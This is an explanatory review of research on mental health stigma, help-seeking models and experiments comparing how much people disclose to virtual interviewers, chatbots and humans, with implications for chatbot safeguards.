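# Stigma, disclosure of mental health problems to AI chatbots, and what it implies for safeguards

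## How people decide to ask for help, and how far stigma stops them

Many people with depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts put off telling anyone, and some never do. Researchers have found that people want to handle the problem alone, doubt that they need help, do not recognise the problem for what it is, or cannot pay for treatment. Stigma is another reason. It includes negative attitudes towards people who have a mental health problem or seek treatment for one, the expectation of meeting those attitudes, and the shame of holding them about oneself.

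People can now disclose mental health problems to general-purpose chatbots, conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT that people use for any task. Disclosure means telling a person or a system about one's own distress or symptoms, whether or not one asks for help. For example, someone can write about wanting to die in the same chat window they used an hour earlier to fix a spreadsheet. If people tell a chatbot what they would hide from a doctor or a friend, its makers have to decide what it should reply and whether it should ever bring in another person. How much these decisions matter depends partly on how people get from feeling bad to asking for help and how far stigma stops them, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots existed.

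### From noticing a problem to using help

The usual account, the stage model of help-seeking, treats asking for help as a series of steps. It comes largely from research on learning, where the puzzle was why pupils who are stuck so often fail to raise a hand. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, built on a sequence that she had proposed in 1981, which ran from becoming aware of a need to evaluating the help received. Gross and McMullen published a similar model in 1982. Later writers on education divided the process more finely, into eight steps:

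1. **Notice a problem.** A difficulty has to register as a problem, and people differ in what they count as one. Someone who has slept badly for a year may take it for normal.
2. **Judge that help is needed.** The person compares the difficulty with their own resources and asks whether anyone else could do something about it.
3. **Decide to seek it.** Here the person weighs benefits against costs. Nelson-Le Gall's examples of costs are becoming indebted to the helper and admitting that one lacks a skill.
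4. **Choose a goal.** Nelson-Le Gall separated "instrumental" help, which is just enough to let people solve the problem themselves, from "executive" help, where someone else solves it for them. In mental health the goal may simply be comfort.
5. **Choose a source.** Candidates differ in competence, in willingness and in how well they know the person.
6. **Ask.** The request needs words and a moment, and some skill in handling the other person.
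7. **Obtain the help.** The helper may refuse, misunderstand or offer the wrong thing, which sends the person back to an earlier step.
8. **Use it and judge it.** What happens here colours the next decision to ask.

People do not always go through these stages in order. A sympathetic visitor can arrive before the host has decided to confide in anyone, so the source of help comes before the decision to seek it. *Autonomy versus support* describes a version that Rickwood and colleagues developed for mental health, which also allows for this. This version begins with the onset of symptoms and has a decision point at every stage, where people can drop out or go back. It also sorts sources by formality. Psychologists and general practitioners are formal, teachers are semi-formal, and friends and family are informal. Self-help is a separate category.

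A chatbot fits awkwardly into that sorting. A scheme that Makara and Karabenick proposed for education in 2013 suits it better. It classifies sources of help as formal or informal, personal or impersonal, face-to-face or mediated by technology, and static, like a textbook, or adaptive, like a teacher. A chatbot adapts as a teacher does but is as impersonal as a textbook, a combination that was rare in 2013. *Young People's Online Help-Seeking and Mental Health Difficulties*, a systematic review, found that research on online help had made little use of theory, and that only two of the studies it covered had applied Rickwood's model. Researchers therefore still need to work out what the stage model implies about chatbots, and then test it.

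### What asking can cost

Psychologists who study the drawbacks of receiving help have written most about self-esteem threat, the sense that needing help shows one to be inadequate. On this view, asking for help means admitting to oneself and to the helper that one has failed to cope. Fisher, Nadler and Whitcher-Alagna reviewed this literature in 1982.

Nelson-Le Gall set out two rival predictions about whom this deters most. On a "vulnerability" view, people with low self-esteem should ask for help least, because they have few good opinions of themselves to fall back on. On a "consistency" view, people with high self-esteem should ask least, because admitting they need help clashes with what they believe about themselves. The evidence she reviewed mostly supported the consistency view. In a 1972 experiment, Tessler and Schwartz had college students listen to taped dialogues and identify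 instances of neurotic behaviour. To raise the stakes, they told the students that performance depended on their own mental health and intelligence. Students with low self-esteem sought help sooner and more often than those with high self-esteem.

The students in that experiment could consult written guidelines instead of asking another person, yet some still held back. An experimenter was running the session, so they still had an audience, but the result suggests that asking for help can be uncomfortable even when the helper cannot think badly of the person asking.

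Nelson-Le Gall questioned this line of research because its subjects were nearly all adults, usually college students in a laboratory, and the tasks, such as simulated stock-market investing, had little to do with their lives. She also objected that it considered the downsides of asking for help but not of going without it, and that it treated self-esteem as a cause of help-seeking but not as an effect, although help that works can leave a person feeling more capable. These problems remain when the theory is applied to mental health, where people also have more to lose by asking. Someone who admits to hearing voices may fear losing a job or custody of a child, which is far more serious than the slight loss of pride a student feels after failing a listening task.

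That larger fear belongs to stigma. *Public knowledge, stigma, and social acceptance toward mental illness* traces the modern concept to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described stigma as an attribute that discredits its bearer in the eyes of others, and to later work by Link and Phelan and by Corrigan. Three kinds matter here:

- **Public stigma** is the negative attitudes in society towards people with mental health problems or people who seek treatment.
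- **Anticipated stigma** is a person's expectation that others would judge them or treat them worse if they found out.
- **Self-stigma** is a person's own lowered view of themselves for having a problem or needing help.

Seeking treatment for a mental health problem carries a stigma separate from that of having the problem. In a 2002 study by Ben-Porath, people who read descriptions of someone with depression rated that person as less emotionally stable, less interesting and less confident when the person was seeking help.

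These deterrents act at different steps. Self-stigma can stop people from recognising a problem in the first place, because calling their bad nights a mental health problem means joining a group they may look down on. Doll, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of help-seeking behaviour in people with mental health problems*, cite earlier evidence that people who wished to keep their distance from the mentally ill were less likely to see a need for professional help themselves. Self-esteem threat affects the decision to seek help, and later the person's willingness to accept and use it. Anticipated stigma also affects that decision, and then the choice of source and the wording of the request, since these determine who will know and how much. Public stigma does direct harm only after the person has told somebody, through how the listener responds. Other personal losses, such as loss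 of privacy or of control over what happens next, also come mostly after the request, so people have to guess at them in advance.

### A doctor, a friend and a chatbot already open

Suppose a woman has had four panic attacks in two months. During each one, her heart races, her hands tingle, and for ten minutes she is sure she is dying.

She must get through most of the steps before she says anything to a doctor. She has to decide that something is wrong, that it will not pass by itself, and that it is worth an appointment. Then she has to book one and describe the attacks aloud to a professional, who will put them on her record. She may worry about who reads that record, or about leaving with a prescription she did not want. But a doctor, unlike the two alternatives, can examine her, which could rule out a heart condition.

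A friend is easier to reach than a doctor, and the conversation can be vaguer, but the friend's opinion matters more to the person asking for help. The friend may treat her as fragile afterwards or tell someone else, and she will owe a favour. Nelson-Le Gall cites research in which people with high self-esteem were less willing to ask for help when they could not repay it. People may also not want to be a burden.

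The chatbot is open on her phone because she has been using it to rewrite a job application. At two in the morning, after the fourth attack, she asks it why a person's hands would tingle. She thinks she is asking about a physical symptom. The reply mentions panic attacks among other causes. She types that it has happened before, then that she has stopped taking the train. She has now disclosed her symptoms and received some help, which are steps six and seven, but she reaches step one only when she reads the answer. Nobody she knows has seen the conversation, though she may still read the word "panic" and think she is weak. She may feel relieved and drop the matter, or the information may lead her to see a doctor.

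Three predictions follow from the example. First, people should expect less judgment when they talk to a chatbot, because no acquaintance or professional is there to judge them. Second, this should hold only as far as they believe it. Someone who suspects that staff read the conversations, or that the system might alert a relative, still has reason to expect judgment. Third, if stigma drives the choice, the people who most expect judgment should shift furthest from human listeners to chatbots.

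A chatbot may leave self-stigma intact because the judgment comes from the user. A kind reply might soften that judgment, but the absence of another person does not do so by itself. At best, the chatbot offers stigma buffering, which means it spares users exposure to other people's judgment without changing the attitudes that produce it.

The last prediction is that disclosure to a chatbot can begin before the person has decided to seek help, or has even noticed a problem. If so, research that looks for disclosure only among people who set out to find support will miss some of it. A helpline number may also seem out of place to a user who thought they were only asking about a physical symptom, such as tingling hands.

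### How strong the deterrent is

The broadest attempt to measure how far stigma stops people from seeking help is a review by Clement, Schauman and colleagues (2015), *What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?* They searched the literature from 1980 to 2011 and found 144 studies with 90,189 participants. Across the studies that measured an association, the median was d = −0.27, with more stigma linked to less help-seeking. The statistic d expresses the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. A gap of 0.27 is noticeable but modest. If one person were picked at random from a high-stigma group and one from a low-stigma group, the low-stigma person would be more inclined to seek help about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no association. The equivalent correlation is about −0.13, so stigma would account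 for roughly 2% of the variation in help-seeking.

Clement and colleagues also looked at which barriers people report, and stigma ranked fourth. The stigma-related barrier people reported most often was concern about disclosure, which a chatbot might change. Stigma deterred young people, men, ethnic minorities, and people in the military and health professions more than it deterred others. Its effect could therefore be small overall but serious for some people in these groups, such as a nineteen-year-old military recruit.

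One problem with this median is that the studies behind it measured "help-seeking" in different ways. Many asked what people would do, or would advise a friend to do. *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking* (Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues, 2017) therefore includes only studies that measured whether people had actually sought help, and that sampled general populations instead of patients. That left 27 studies with 31,677 participants. The paper reports odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that people with more of the given kind of stigma were less likely to have sought help.

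| What the studies measured | Studies | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own negative attitudes to seeking help | 13 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.88) |
| A person's own stigmatising attitudes to people with mental illness | 6 | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98) |
| Self-stigma | 5 | 0.88 (0.76 to 1.03) |
| Perceived public stigma (what a person thinks the public thinks) | 13 | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
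| Unspecified or mixed stigma | 7 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.15) |

If 22.5% of a group would otherwise seek help, an odds ratio of 0.88 lowers that to about 20%, and one of 0.80 lowers it to about 19%. By the usual conversion, which is only a rough guide to scale, the d of −0.27 from Clement and colleagues corresponds to an odds ratio near 0.61, much further from 1 than any in the table. Part of that difference may be an artefact of how the studies reported their results. Some compared high scorers with low scorers, others may have reported the change for each point on a scale, and many did not make clear which they had done. An odds ratio of 0.97 per point would compound to about 0.74 over ten points.

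The interval in the self-stigma row runs from about a quarter lower odds of seeking help to slightly higher odds, so the result is too imprecise to show an effect or rule one out. The measure was also weak. Three of the five studies relied on a single question, and most asked whether the person would be embarrassed to seek help. Embarrassment fits self-stigma poorly because it involves a real or imagined audience, and other researchers classify much the same question as a measure of anticipated stigma. The finding on perceived public stigma is firmer. Across thirteen studies, people's beliefs about public opinion had no detectable association with whether they got help.

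A person's general belief that society judges mental health problems harshly seems to do little to keep them from seeing a doctor. If judgment deters them, it is probably their own or that of particular people, such as a friend or manager. Fear of society's judgment in general may therefore be a weak explanation for why people confide in chatbots.

There is a larger body of work on self-stigma alone. *Self-Stigma of Seeking Help* (Vogel and Wade, 2022) covers 145 articles, and the strength of the relationship depends heavily on what researchers compared self-stigma with. Self-stigma had a strong negative relationship with attitudes to help-seeking (120 articles) and a moderate one with intentions to seek help (74 articles). Its relationship with later help-seeking behaviour was also moderate, but only three articles measured this. Its relationship with decisions to look for information online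 was small, based on four articles.

Those four articles are the closest the older literature comes to testing the chatbot predictions. Self-stigma seems to matter less for looking something up in private, where no one else is watching, than for counselling. It still has some effect, as one would expect if part of the burden of seeking help is internal. But reading a web page is also a small commitment, and any obstacle will look smaller when the task is easy. These four articles cannot show whether privacy or ease explains the difference.

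### Why attitudes, intentions and behaviour give different answers

Stigma tends to look weaker in studies that come closer to measuring what people do. Some of this is because questionnaires can inflate the correlation between self-stigma and attitudes to seeking help. Researchers usually measure both in one sitting, from the same respondent, and the questions overlap. Fischer and Turner's classic 1970 scale of attitudes to help-seeking, for example, includes how well a person tolerates the stigma of treatment, so a person who dreads that stigma will score badly on both measures. Even so, the correlation is not always large. *Self-Stigma, Social Stigma, and Attitudes Toward Seeking Psychological Help Among University Students* (Sancaktar, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.23 between self-stigma and attitudes among 457 undergraduates in Gaziantep, Türkiye, which amounts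 to about 5% of the variation.

Intentions have a different weakness, because people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical situation. Doll and colleagues questioned a random sample of residents aged 16 to 40, drawn from the population register of the Swiss canton of Bern, and followed up three years later. Their analysis covers the 307 who by then had a mental disorder or at least some sign of a mental health problem. At the start, 84.7% of these people said they would probably or definitely seek professional help for a serious emotional problem, but 22.5% sought any over the three years.

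Stated intention barely predicted who would seek help. Of the 260 people who had said they would, 61 (23%) did, compared with 8 (17%) of the 47 who had said they would not. Poor work or social functioning at the start was a far better predictor. Of the 27 people with poor functioning, 20 went on to seek help, compared with 49 of the other 280. Having sought help before was the next best predictor.

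One form of stigma still predicted whether people sought help. Doll and colleagues asked people how embarrassed they would be if their friends knew they were getting professional help. The more embarrassed they expected to be, the less likely they were to seek help over the next three years, though the raw correlation was only −0.14. Perceived public stigma did not predict help-seeking. This pattern fits the suspicion that the opinions of people they know deter people more than public opinion does. It also gives some support to the first prediction about chatbots, since a private conversation should remove the embarrassment of friends finding out.

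The study probably overstates the treatment gap. The question about intentions concerned a *serious* emotional problem, but one positive answer to a screening question was enough to put someone in the sample. Some people who did not seek help may have reasonably judged that they did not need it. They would have stopped at step two of the stage model, mostly for reasons other than stigma.

Most studies of stigma and behaviour are also hard to interpret because they question people once and ask about help they have already had. Someone who has had therapy may think better of it as a result, in which case the behaviour produced the attitude. Only four of the 27 studies that Schnyder and colleagues pooled followed people over time. In those four, negative attitudes to seeking help still predicted less help-seeking, but stigmatising attitudes to people with mental illness no longer did. Individual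 studies still disagree. *Dominant Cultural and Personal Stigma Beliefs* cites a study of patients in which self-stigma and expected stigma predicted later use of services, and a longitudinal study in which expected stigma did not.

Surveys that ask whether people would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts also measure intentions, and the Bern figures suggest that intentions may be a poor guide to what people do. The gap between intention and action could well be narrower for chatbots, since there is no appointment to book and no receptionist to face, but showing this would require looking at what people type.

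Research from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned the older estimates, though much of it counts or describes barriers without measuring how strongly they deter people. *Determinants of mental health help-seeking in Europe*, a 2026 review, sorts the influences on help-seeking into three groups: personal characteristics, such as beliefs and background; how badly people need help; and what makes help available. Personal characteristics appeared in ten studies, need in nine and availability in three, but these counts reflect what researchers chose to study and don't rank the causes. Akinlotan, Vidanage and O'connor (2026), in *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, brought together research on how people with a diagnosis experience stigma, and they call stigma one of the most pervasive barriers to recovery. Such accounts are good evidence of what stigma feels like, but they cannot show how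 many people it keeps from seeking help, especially since people with a diagnosis have already reached a professional.

Recent evidence suggests that stigma deters people from confiding in some listeners more than others, which is relevant to chatbots. *Mental illness stigma and its impact on help-seeking behavior*, a 2026 survey of 1,085 residents of Saudi Arabia's Eastern Region, found that 33.8% thought it highly likely that fear of stigma would keep them from discussing mental health with relatives and friends, while 21.2% thought the same about seeking professional help. Respondents were guessing at their own motives, but the difference is plausible because a relative's good opinion is harder to replace than a doctor's. Self-stigma may not follow the same pattern. *Mental health literacy and help-seeking*, a 2025 study of about 300 people, found no detectable link between self-stigma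 and intentions to seek help from informal sources.

*Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a 2025 review, covers ten quantitative papers on help-seeking. Most found that stigma lowered people's intentions to seek help or their use of it, but two found the reverse. In one of those two, stigma was associated with more help-seeking from professionals and less from friends and family. A study that combined both kinds of help-seeking could have found no effect even though people were changing whom they told. In the qualitative studies, interviewees described shame and a fear of how others would react.

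## Experiments with a virtual interviewer

In 2014 a team at the University of Southern California (USC) used an animated interviewer to test whether people disclose more to a machine when they believe no human is listening. Much of the confidence that people will tell a machine what they hide from a person comes from that experiment.

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at USC, cites a 1973 study by Greist and colleagues in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than in a traditional assessment. It also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more on computer forms than through older methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. With a computer form, nobody hears the answers as they are given, but there is also no warm interviewer to put people at ease, which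 helps them disclose more. The USC team wanted to keep the warmth and change only what people believed about who was listening.

### One interviewer, two descriptions

The interviewer, Ellie, was an animated woman on a screen, part of a system called SimSensei that the team had built for mental health screening. Ellie spoke, nodded, and offered sympathy at suitable moments. An interview began with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with a cheerful topic, such as what the person was proudest of. *Clinical interviewing by a virtual human agent with automatic behavior analysis* (Rizzo, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) says the interview lasted 20 minutes. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), an article written for the university, reports that Ellie also asked intimate questions, such as what people felt guilty about and what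 they wished they could erase from memory.

The team recruited 239 adults through the classified-ads website Craigslist. An experimenter told some of them that artificial intelligence ran the conversation. The others were told that Ellie was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room, who could see and hear them, would hold the conversation using pre-recorded questions. Both groups were told that the system preserved their anonymity and that nobody else would be in the room. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest, so the team could separate the effect of what participants believed about who was in control from the effect of who actually was.

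Afterwards participants filled in questionnaires. One measured fear of disclosure, for example whether they had been afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to present oneself in a good light, by how far they agreed with statements such as "I never regret my decisions". A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

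| Average score | Told it was a computer | Told a human operated it | Software really ran it | A human really operated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of disclosure | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid and less concerned with looking good (impression management). Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.75 for fear, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.39. At that size, someone who was told they were talking to a computer would be less afraid than someone who was told they were talking to a human about 61 times in 100. For impression management, they report d = 0.37 with a p-value of .05, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference in usability (d = 0.30) was not significant.

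Whether a human or software actually operated Ellie made no detectable difference to participants' fear or impression management. It affected only usability, which was better when a human operated her (d = 0.52), probably because the software made more mistakes. The human operators chose from the same questions and responses as the software, so Ellie behaved much the same way in both cases.

A second article on the experiment, led by Gale Lucas and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, added measures that did not rely on self-ratings. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that an outside observer rated how willing people were to disclose when Ellie asked something sensitive, such as how close they were to their family, and that the researchers analysed video of their faces for emotion. People who believed that no human was watching were rated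 as more open and showed more intense sadness. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but neither measure directly shows how much people revealed. Both articles draw on the same 239 recruits, so their results are not independent.

The comparison is also less reliable than the design suggests. The team dropped everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie. By subtraction, that was 64 people, more than a quarter of the sample. After other losses, the main analysis covered 145 people. Participants answered this question after the interview, so the interview may have influenced their answers. Someone who was told that a human was listening, but felt relaxed throughout, might have concluded that it was only software. Dropping that person would leave the tenser members of the "human" group and exaggerate the difference.

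The experiment measured how people respond when they believe a hidden person is listening behind the machine. Every participant talked to Ellie, with no human interviewer for comparison, so it did not test Abrams's claim that patients are more willing to disclose to virtual humans than to actual ones.

### Service members and the post-deployment form

The same group later studied American service members returning from deployment, who had more to lose by disclosing symptoms. Returning service members complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, which includes three yes-or-no questions about the core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance, and being constantly on guard. The answers go into their military health records, and they fear that they might lose a posting or a security clearance because of a positive result.

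*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared how 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, back from a year in Afghanistan, reported symptoms on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer that followed the same script of small talk, questions about symptoms and a cheerful ending. Out of three possible symptoms, they reported an average of 0.25 on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer. These averages are based on only 6, 8 and 19 "yes" answers, respectively.

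The virtual interviewer's questions were also easier to answer yes to. On the official form, people could answer yes only if an experience "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" had left them "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled" in the past month. The interviewer asked about any recent times they had felt jumpy or easily startled. A man who had jumped at a slammed car door the week before could truthfully answer no on the form and yes to the interviewer.

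A second study of 126 serving and former members of the military therefore used identical wording on the anonymous form and in the interview. Participants reported 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a smaller gap that was no longer statistically significant (p = .08).

Lucas and colleagues report that among people who scored below the median on a standard PTSD checklist, the average rose from 0.17 on the anonymous form to 0.53 in the interview, while among those above the median it hardly changed (1.95 and 1.92). They suggest that a virtual interviewer could detect people whom written screening misses. Regression to the mean could also explain the difference between the groups. Participants completed the checklist and the form in the same session, both in writing, so anyone who under-reported on one for some temporary reason probably did so on the other. A group chosen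 for low scores will include some people who would score higher if asked again, and a group chosen for high scores will include some who would score lower. If this moved each group's average by about 0.2 in opposite directions, and the interview raised everyone's score by about 0.16, the result would be almost exactly what the team found.

Even with the same wording, the comparison has other problems. Everyone filled in the anonymous form before the interview, which gave them time to think about the questions. A spoken, open question also encourages people to tell a story more than a tick box does. And nobody checked the answers against a clinician's diagnosis, so the extra symptoms could reflect either greater honesty or a looser standard for what counts as a symptom.

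The interviewer did not raise symptom reports detectably more among active-duty participants than among veterans, as one might expect if fear of consequences were driving the results. Active-duty participants reported far fewer symptoms than veterans (0.16 against 1.27). However, the wide margin of error on the active-duty average suggests that this group was small, so the study could easily have missed a difference in the interviewer's effect.

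### Record, observer and rapport

People who call a machine "anonymous" or "safe" may mean that nothing goes on their record, that nobody is listening, or that it puts them at ease. We can roughly separate these meanings by comparing the USC studies. Each setting in the table below nominally differs from the one above it in only one respect.

| Setting | Answers go on a named record | Person believes someone is listening live | Rapport |
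|---|---|---|---|
| Official military form | Yes | No | No |
| Anonymous form | No | No | No |
| Virtual interviewer, described as automated | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual interviewer, described as human-operated | No | Yes | Yes |

Taking away the record made no detectable difference among the 24 Guard members, but a large effect could go undetected in a sample that small. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Warner and colleagues in which service members reported two to four times as many mental health problems anonymously as on the official form. Some of that gap may come from who volunteered, because Warner's team compared volunteers with the wider sample, whereas the USC team questioned the same people each way. Users of newer chatbots also worry about the record separately from being judged. In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, a 2026 qualitative study, people using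 a language-model chatbot called Zenny described a space free of judgment but still held back sensitive information to protect their privacy.

The evidence on rapport is the weakest, because the interview and the anonymous form differed in many ways besides warmth. de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020), in *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion*, came closer to isolating the effect of warmth. They made 128 people feel left out on a mock social network, then had half of them talk it over with a sympathetic chatbot while the rest answered questions and received a bare acknowledgment. The chatbot group ended in a better mood, but the outcome measured was mood, not how much people disclosed.

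Rapport may even make people less candid, because they may want to impress a machine that seems human. Gratch and colleagues raise this possibility, citing doctoral research by Vardoulakis. It found that over repeated sessions people increasingly slanted their answers to look good to a virtual human, but did so less and less with a text-based system. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites work by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots drew more disclosure, but also slightly more of this slanting. Extra disclosure can also be a problem for companies that make chatbots. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) warns that language models may create an artificial rapport that leads people to reveal more and more sensitive information.

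The evidence is strongest for the remaining factor, the observer. In the 2014 experiment, only the description of the interviewer changed, while the interviewer itself, the setting and the promise of anonymity stayed the same.

### From Ellie to language models

Neither USC project varied how much stigma participants faced or felt, so neither can show that stigma made them hold back. Fear of disclosure, as the 2014 questionnaire measured it, resembles anticipated stigma, but people without a mental health problem can also fear looking foolish in front of a stranger. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants’ verbal self-disclosure* (Kang, 2010), an earlier paper from the same institute, concluded that virtual humans can elicit more self-disclosure from socially anxious people than human interviewers can. This finding is more relevant to stigma, though social anxiety is also a general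 fear of judgment rather than a specific fear of being judged for a mental health problem.

Ellie is also a poor stand-in for a current chatbot. It used a fixed set of questions and responses, and people met it once, for a short interview arranged by researchers. Someone using ChatGPT at home chooses the subject and can return to it for months. ChatGPT also lacks Ellie's animated face, which could matter. *From robots to chatbots*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which users disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when its interface included a visual cue. This suggests that people might disclose more to a text-only chatbot than to an animated character.

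The closest equivalent study with a language model suggests that believing one's partner is a machine has the opposite effect. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had students at German universities swap answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance by either real people or PaLM 2, a Google model. As at USC, the researchers varied what students were told about their partner independently of whether it was true. Among 334 students, those told that their partner was an AI felt less close to it (3.7 against 4.2 on a nine-point scale) and wrote shorter replies than those told it was a person.

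This doesn't directly contradict the USC result. The students who were told that their partner was human thought they were getting to know a fellow student, which gave them a reason to make an effort. An unseen stranger watching a health interview only gives people a reason to be careful. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded anyone with mental health problems, so their participants probably had less to hide. But the study does suggest that believing they are talking to a computer may make people less inclined to make an effort as well as less afraid.

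*Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025) found that automation had no significant effect on how stirred or how positive interviewees felt. The automated version used pre-recorded video, which some interviewees may have taken for a live person. If so, the result agrees with the 2014 finding that who or what runs an interview matters little to people who do not know. In *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, Cheng (2026) randomly assigned 388 students in China to a language-model counselling agent or a control condition. The agent made students more willing to disclose, partly, it seems, because they felt a stronger alliance with it, a sense of working together as client and counsellor. This supports rapport as an explanation, but willingness is only an intention, and the Swiss study of help-seeking showed that intentions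 can predict little. In another 2026 experiment, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, a chatbot did no better than a human.

In interviews, chatbot users sound more like the 2014 participants. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), eleven people with mental health disorders valued language models as a nonjudgmental outlet, and one felt freer to tell ChatGPT things they had kept from a therapist. Another hesitated to type thoughts that felt stupid, then reasoned that "it's just AI". These accounts show that some people do find it easier to confide in AI, but everyone in the study had already chosen to use a chatbot.

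### The effect of a listener in the next room

In the 2014 experiment, a few sentences about a colleague in another room made people more guarded. One participant complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." That colleague was a stranger with no power over participants' lives. Chatbot users have more to fear from a company employee who reads their chat and can alert the police or a relative.

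However, such an employee may read the chat only later, or never. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people write their answers and seal them in an envelope in front of the interviewer. People answer more honestly this way than aloud, even though they know that someone will eventually open the envelope. The USC researchers also filmed all participants, regardless of what participants had been told about Ellie, so the fear they measured was mostly of being heard in the moment. The possibility of later review might therefore deter people less than a live listener did. But merely being told that a human was watching reduced openness, so a safeguard that depends on human reviewers may discourage some of the disclosures it is meant to catch.

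## Experiments in which people were no more open with a chatbot

In the 2014 USC experiment, people were less guarded when they believed that only a computer was listening, but later experiments with chatbots have often not found this. In *Digital Confessions*, an experiment with 286 people, those who talked to a chatbot rated what they had disclosed as no more intimate than did those who talked to a human. In other experiments, people were less willing to confide in a chatbot than in a human, wrote it shorter answers, or thought it more judgmental than a human who behaved identically. However, the participants' tasks differed between these experiments, as did the kind of human the chatbot was compared with.

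### An imagined consultation

For *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues asked 373 adults from an online research panel to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone got the same script, which opened with "I've been feeling really disconnected from my friends and family" and ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. One group imagined the exchange face to face, a second saw it as a phone screenshot of a text conversation with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third saw it as a conversation with "MindGuideBot", labelled as an AI system.

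Participants then rated how likely they would be to disclose private mental health information to this doctor or chatbot. They also rated how unconstrained they would feel, which the researchers call disinhibition.

| Average rating | Face to face (98 people) | Doctor by text (141) | Chatbot (134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to disclose | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Disinhibition | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
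| Agreement that they had chatted with a machine (1 to 7) | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a human, whether in person or by text, but their data clearly support only the comparison with a face-to-face doctor. The effect size for that comparison was d = 0.59, meaning that someone imagining the doctor in the room would be more willing to disclose than someone imagining the chatbot about 66 times in 100. More than half of the drop in willingness (0.55 of 0.93 points) came from moving the doctor from the room to a phone screen.

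The remaining difference, between the texting doctor and the chatbot, was not statistically significant (p = .150). Without the correction for making three comparisons, the p-value would be about .05, so a small preference for the doctor may well be real. The confidence interval runs from 0.83 points worse for the chatbot to 0.09 points better. If the comparison was sound, the chatbot had at most a trivial advantage.

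People who had supposedly texted a doctor mostly agreed that they had chatted with a machine, scoring 5.12 out of 7. If they meant it, the experiment compared two machines, one of which had a human name. They may instead have thought the question was about the phone. Even people who had imagined sitting in a room with a doctor averaged 3.10, well above the bottom of the scale, so the question probably confused some of them. Either way, the texting condition is weak evidence about how people respond to a human.

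The disinhibition result is harder to reconcile with the theory that a machine frees people from fear of judgment. If the theory is right, the chatbot group should have felt less constrained than the others. Instead, their average disinhibition score was the lowest of the three groups, although the differences were small enough to be chance (p = .197). However, disinhibition and willingness to disclose correlated at 0.88, so the questionnaire barely separated feeling free to talk from being willing to.

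Participants in this experiment guessed what they would do in a hypothetical consultation and did not actually disclose anything. Many of them presumably had no voices or visions to report. Intentions like these predicted little in the Swiss study of help-seeking.

Alsaad and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask the first questions and transfer patients to a human when they hesitate or when a sensitive topic comes up. But people in their study were also less willing to disclose to a doctor by text than in person, so a human who takes over in the same chat window may recover little of the lost openness.

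### One chatbot, two introductions

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues. Each of 22 adults talked about their own life with two chat partners, in random order. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot, following the same script of questions about health, work, social life and personal goals.

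People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction changes how people respond, even when they do not believe it.

This makes the experiment hard to compare with the 2014 one, whose main analysis kept only people who believed what they had been told about Ellie. Laban's experiment measured the effect of a human name and job title on people who mostly doubted them. A name might prompt good manners, such as answering at length, without making anyone feel watched. The questions were also fairly neutral, so people had little to hide from Sam even if they believed he was real.

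Longer answers are not necessarily more revealing, either. Dolan reports that answers to Chatbot D12 expressed stronger positive and negative emotions, much as people in the 2014 study showed more intense sadness when they thought no human was watching. Kleinert and colleagues similarly found that students wrote shorter replies to a supposed AI (about 182 words, against 198 in the other group), but that these replies were just as dense in self-disclosure, with a score of about 34 in both groups.

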